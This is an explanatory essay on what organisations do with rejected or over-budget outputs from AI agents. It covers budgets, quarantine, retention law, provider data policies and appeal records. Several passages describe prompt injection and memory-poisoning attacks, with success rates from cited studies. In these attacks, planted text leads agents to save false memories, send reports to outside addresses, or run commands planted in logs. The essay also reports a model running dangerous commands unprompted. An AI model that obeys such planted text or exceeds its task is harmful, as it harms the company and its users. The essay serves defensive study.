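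An AI agent loses nothing when a delegator refuses to pay, but a vendor that charges by result loses money. Such a vendor could reasonably let the buyer inspect a failed result for free but charge for any part she uses. That rule would be hard to enforce for text, because a buyer can reuse an idea without copying a sentence.

### Keeping the work and holding the limit

A delegator can keep unfinished work without extending the budget. Sonthalia and colleagues did this in their benchmark by scoring any file that a stopped agent had delivered and filling in missing answers with uninformative ones.

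Keeping the work can even make the limit easier to enforce. In the earlier example, the unfinished project was worth nothing, so the funder had a strong reason to rescue it. Suppose it is worth 40 as it stands. Finishing would cost 70 and add only 60 in value, so he now does better to stop. He loses 20 overall, compared with 30 if he finishes and 60 if he discards the work. If P is the value of the unfinished work, finishing pays only when

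V − P > C − B

The higher P is, the less tempting a rescue becomes.

The strongest objection to keeping the draft is that the person who proposed the project may gain from it even if it is never finished. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the threat to stop deters her only if she loses from an unfinished project. Suppose the analyst needs only seven sections, and her company pays the bill. She could order ten every month on a budget she knows covers seven, and the limit would never deter her. Deleting the draft would end this habit, but it would also destroy work the company has paid for.

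Charging her for the overrun is a cheaper deterrent than discarding the report. If the extra $0.60 comes out of her budget for the next report, she can keep this one and still has a reason to plan better. The company should base the charge on her total spending over several tasks, because the cost of identical runs varies so much that a single overrun is weak evidence about her judgement.

A record of each overrun helps only if someone uses it. If one report in twenty exceeds $5, the analyst can ignore it. If fifteen in twenty do, either the limit is too low or the reports are too ambitious, and she should decide whether she would have ordered them at their real price. Accepting them one at a time lets her avoid that decision. The remaining way to enforce the limit is to pay less, which works only with a vendor whose price depends on the result.

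Refusing all further money would sometimes be a mistake. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had hit the limit, this time stating the limit but not enforcing it. Opus 5's average score at detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 1 is perfect. GPT 5.6 Sol gained only 0.074 at matching products to searches, and still scored about half as much as when it judged each product separately. So an overrun alone doesn't show whether more money would be well spent.

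For small sums, the analyst can decide on a top-up herself by comparing the cost of finishing the work with the value of finishing it. She should allow only one or two top-ups, since the agent's estimate is probably too low. For a project costing thousands of dollars, a company could require approval from a budget holder who did not propose it, and whose role is roughly that of the outside lender. That person will find it easier to say no, but may also reject some slow projects that would have paid off.

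## When the rejected output is itself dangerous, private or illegal to keep

Some rejected outputs can do harm simply because someone reads or stores them, unlike a report whose only fault is that it cost $5.60. Keeping potentially harmful outputs until a person has looked at them may be the wrong default.

### Who should have access

Hazardous technical content is text that would help someone carry out a serious attack, for example with a pathogen or on a power grid. A warning label is little use because the harm comes from reading the text. The delegator can't judge whether the refusal was a false alarm without reading the text, and if she asked for the content on purpose, the review would give her what she wanted. Any reviewer should be a cleared specialist with no stake in the task. A company without such a person should delete the text and take any dispute to the model's provider.

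The customer's data in section 4 is easier to deal with, because it is also in the company's customer database and the extra copy can be destroyed without loss. The privacy officer can confirm the breach, note which record the agent used and delete the paragraph. The analyst needs to know that the paragraph was deleted, but not what it contained.

If a rejected draft contains a credential, such as a password or an API key, the owner should cancel it first and then check whether anyone has used it. Deleting the draft isn't enough if the credential has also reached a log or a chat channel, but once cancelled, it is harmless wherever copies remain. Investigators can identify it by its last few characters without seeing the rest.

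Some rejected outputs contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker planted, perhaps on a web page, for any AI system that reads them. A person can usually read such text safely, and security staff need the exact wording to find out where else it went, but another agent may obey it. People can therefore have access, but agents should have it only if they have no tools and someone checks whatever they write.

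Some material is illegal to possess, most importantly sexual images of children. Following the ordinary quarantine procedure could break the law in these cases, because it involves saving copies and getting second opinions. Staff should stop opening, copying or forwarding the material, block access to it and immediately contact the company's lawyers or the legally designated authority.

### How stored output causes harm later

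Many agents have a memory, where they save notes to read in later sessions. Suppose the market-report agent reads a competitor's web page where someone has planted the claim that finished reports always go to a certain outside address. The company rejects the report, but the agent may already have saved the claim as a fact about the company. As *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out, agents can save corrupted text from their tools during normal operation, so the attacker doesn't need access to the memory.

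In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases of contaminated memory. The table shows how often the agent later responded as the attacker intended.

| What the attacker planted | No defence | Check before saving | Several defences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful note | 45.4% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Several notes that do harm only together | 51.7% | 22.5% | 11.6% |
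| A note that does harm only during a certain task | 76.7% | 27.8% | 14.2% |
| All cases | 62.6% | 20.1% | 10.7% |

Checking notes when they are saved works well on openly harmful ones but misses many that look harmless until a later task makes them harmful. The combined defences reduced accuracy on ordinary work only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%. Notes from tools or other agents did more damage than notes from users, which is worrying because rejected output reaches the next agent by those two routes. Human reviewers had selected the cases for being realistic and harmful, so the percentages measure how susceptible the models are, not how often such attacks happen.

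*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would save false memories about a user from a document and act on them in later sessions. In one set of tests, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory 99.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64.2%. When the memory was meant to change an agent's actions, Sonnet saved it in only 6.5% of tests. Such attacks succeeded from start to finish, with the model reading the document and later acting on the memory in a related task, in 3% to 66% of tests, depending on the model. Instructions against saving memories from outside documents helped unevenly. The best-optimised version cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false memories from 95% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised it to 64.6%.

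Logs are dangerous for the same reason, and asking an agent to read them is an obvious way to find out why a task failed. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models to investigate and fix problems. The models ran the planted command word for word in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When told to report findings without carrying out fixes, every model except Llama ran it in under 2% of trials, while Llama still ran it in 30%. Google's filter caught none of the 32 planted texts and Microsoft's caught one, although both recognised the same texts when the surrounding log format was removed.

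Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, some of which described repairs that someone had already made. As Shah recommends, an agent that examines a failed run should therefore have read-only tools, and a person should confirm any change it proposes.

Ordinary mistakes can persist in an agent's memory even without an attacker. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent's performance fell sharply within 500 tasks after errors were added to its memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent draws a faulty lesson from one run, the lesson shapes the next run, and the agent draws the same faulty lesson again. Agents did better when they stored only trajectories and outcomes and worked out fresh guidance for each task. That favours keeping the record of a failed run over the agent's summary of what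 it learned, but a raw record may contain planted instructions word for word. Each stored item needs a label giving its source, so that software can keep untrusted text away from agents with tools.

Deleted text can still affect a model for a while. As a model reads, the server saves intermediate calculations in a cache so that it doesn't have to repeat them. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026), a model given identical text made a different later decision when the cache still held calculations from a cancelled branch of work. According to Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, this happened in 25 of 63 audited cases across seven families of open models, and rebuilding the cache fixed every one. They expect the problem mainly in sessions that stay open after the cancellation, so starting a new session should usually avoid it.

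Training can make the effect permanent. A company that trains its own model on old transcripts may include rejected ones by accident, unless each transcript records whether its output was rejected. Deleting the text afterwards doesn't change the finished model. Anthropic says that deleting a chat on its consumer plans keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove it from models already trained on it.

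Lastly, a thief may break into the store. Quarantine gathers a company's most sensitive text in one place, with labels a thief could use to find the valuable items. The longer the company keeps rejected outputs, the more a thief can steal. At five policy failures a day, a break-in would expose 35 outputs if the company keeps them for a week and 3,650 if it keeps them for two years.

### Text that someone has already read

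Access rules can't keep rejected text from a delegator who watched the agent write it. Chat services usually stream their replies. If a check rejects a reply halfway through, the software can clear the screen, but the user has already read the first half and may have copied it. A program that receives the stream may already have acted on that half.

The safest method is to check the complete reply before showing any of it, but this makes users wait. If a reply has 1,000 tokens and the model writes 50 a second, users wait 20 seconds plus the time for the check, whereas streaming would show them the first words almost at once.

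Streaming moderation is a compromise in which a second model reads the reply as it is written and can stop it at any point. A moderator trained on complete replies does worse on fragments, so Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained one on partial replies. After reading an average of 18% of the reply, it was nearly as accurate as a full check, scoring above 0.95 on a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms. In the example, 18% is 180 tokens, or 3.6 seconds of writing. A user who sees the text immediately could read it before the moderator reacts. Delaying the text by 3.6 seconds would prevent this in a typical case, but not when the moderator needs longer than average.

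Another approach is to stop a reply before it becomes harmful. The system in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial reply would be. It scored 81.9 out of 100 on streamed output, compared with 80.4 for a leading system of the same size, and a smaller version missed 3.5% of harmful replies. False alarms are hard to review because the system stops the reply before the model writes the predicted text. A user who appeals has no finished passage to point to, and a reviewer can only judge whether the forecast was reasonable.

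The delay matters much less when an agent does the work. The analyst doesn't need to watch her report appear word by word, so the software can run every check before she sees any of it. Streaming is worth the risk mainly in conversation, where a 20-second wait would make the service unpleasant.

### Duties to keep and duties to delete

The law sometimes decides how long a company keeps a rejected output, and different laws can point in opposite directions.

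Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override both periods. These duties do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, because the regulation that postponed Article 14 also postponed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

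The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to rejected output that contains personal data. Article 5 allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Article 17 lets a person ask the company to erase their data, and the company normally has a month to respond. It can refuse where it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs them for a legal claim.

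The two laws conflict less than they seem to, because Article 12 requires a record of events, not the full text of every output. Suppose a check rejects a recruitment system's assessment because it includes an applicant's medical history. The company can log that the check rejected the assessment at 14:05 for containing health data, and that a named officer destroyed it at 16:30. That entry serves the log's purpose without the medical details, so the duty to keep logs is a weak reason to keep the assessment itself.

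Courts can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in copyright cases brought by the New York Times and other news organisations. The order covered most ChatGPT plans and much of the API, including chats users had deleted themselves. A district judge refused to lift the order that June, as MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025) reports.

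OpenAI's general duty to preserve data ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the parties. However, MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) notes that OpenAI still had to preserve later output from certain agreed accounts and data it held from before that date, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. An October 2025 update to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data from April to September. The order never affected customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had not stored their text. A company that promises to delete rejected output within a week should add that a court may require it to keep the output longer.

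Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case of a duty to keep something that is otherwise illegal to hold. American law requires online providers to report apparent abuse material to a national clearing house and to preserve what they reported for a year. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) therefore makes an exception to zero-retention agreements for images that the company's software flags, and staff review those images. A company that only uses a model might not count as a provider under that law, so it can't be sure that it is allowed to keep a copy as evidence.

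### What the providers keep

When the analyst's company deletes a rejected report, the model's provider may still have a copy. Providers generally keep text longer if their software has flagged it.

| Service | Ordinary text | Flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API | Deleted within 30 days | Up to 2 years, and the classifier's scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days, then deleted | Longer if flagged or under investigation |
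| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm, with no stated maximum |
| OpenAI, API with zero retention | Not kept | Images that may show child sexual abuse; other text only under special terms |

The two-year and seven-year periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and the company's consumer plans have the same limits. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains the 30-day minimum for the most capable models, although eligible customers can temporarily use several Fable models with zero retention. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged text and have staff read it. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to several companies' models, has a mode that stores nothing, according to AWS's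 *Data retention*.

Providers have a reason for keeping the most dangerous text longest. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each request and immediately discards it will miss the pattern. This is a good argument for a provider that serves millions of people, but a much weaker one for a company with a few rejected reports a day, which has no such pattern to look for.

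### Keeping less than the full text

A company can often keep enough information to explain a rejection without keeping the harmful text. Deleting the text, however, makes it harder to decide an appeal against a false alarm.

| What the company keeps | What an appeal can establish | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| A hash | Whether a copy that someone produces is the rejected text | Everything else, if nobody has a copy |
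| A category label | Which rule the check applied, and how often | Whether the text broke the rule |
| A redacted copy | Whether the rest of the work was sound | Often the very words in dispute |
| The full text, for an independent reviewer only | Whether the check was right | The delegator's chance to examine the evidence |

An ordinary hash protects short pieces of data poorly. If the hidden item is an eight-digit customer number, a computer can hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a keyed hash, which nobody can test this way without a secret key. Their records average 524 bytes and contain hashes, labels and pointers, with any full text kept in a separate restricted or encrypted store. In 120 test runs with deliberate faults, the step where the fault began could be identified from these records 98.3% of the time, compared with 10.8% and 16.7%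 for two conventional kinds of log. They designed the faults and the records together, which inflates the result. Even a perfect record of this kind, which shows where a text came from, can't show whether a filter misread it.

OpenAI uses labels in Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026. Software looks for misuse across a customer's requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate the alert using its own records and may share the text if it wants to appeal. Labels are workable here because the customer still has the text. If both sides delete it, a wrong label becomes almost impossible to challenge. This could happen under Anthropic's retention limits, because the company may keep a classifier's score for up to five years after the flagged conversation is gone.

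Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of the year. If even one ban in a thousand were wrong, 11,400 account holders would have grounds for an appeal.

Redaction works well when the dispute is about the parts of the document left visible. The analyst can check six sections without seeing the customer's name, but can't tell from a redacted copy whether the name belongs to a private customer or a public company.

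Having an independent reviewer read the output loses the least, because someone can still compare the text with the rule. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began introducing in phases in autumn 2026, sends alerts to the customer's staff and lets the customer store the monitored data. Regulated firms had asked for this because their rules limit who may see legal material or drug-safety reports. The customer's reviewers are independent of the person who assigned the task, but not of the company that wants the work, so they suit personal data better than hazardous technical content. They may also lack facts that the analyst knows, so she should be able to explain in writing what she asked for and why, even if she can't see what the agent wrote.

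For most policy failures, the company could encrypt the full text and let one reviewer open it during a short appeal period, perhaps two weeks. It would then destroy the text and keep the label, the keyed hash and the decision. The software can redact credentials immediately, because no appeal depends on the characters of a password. Material that is illegal to possess should never enter the scheme.
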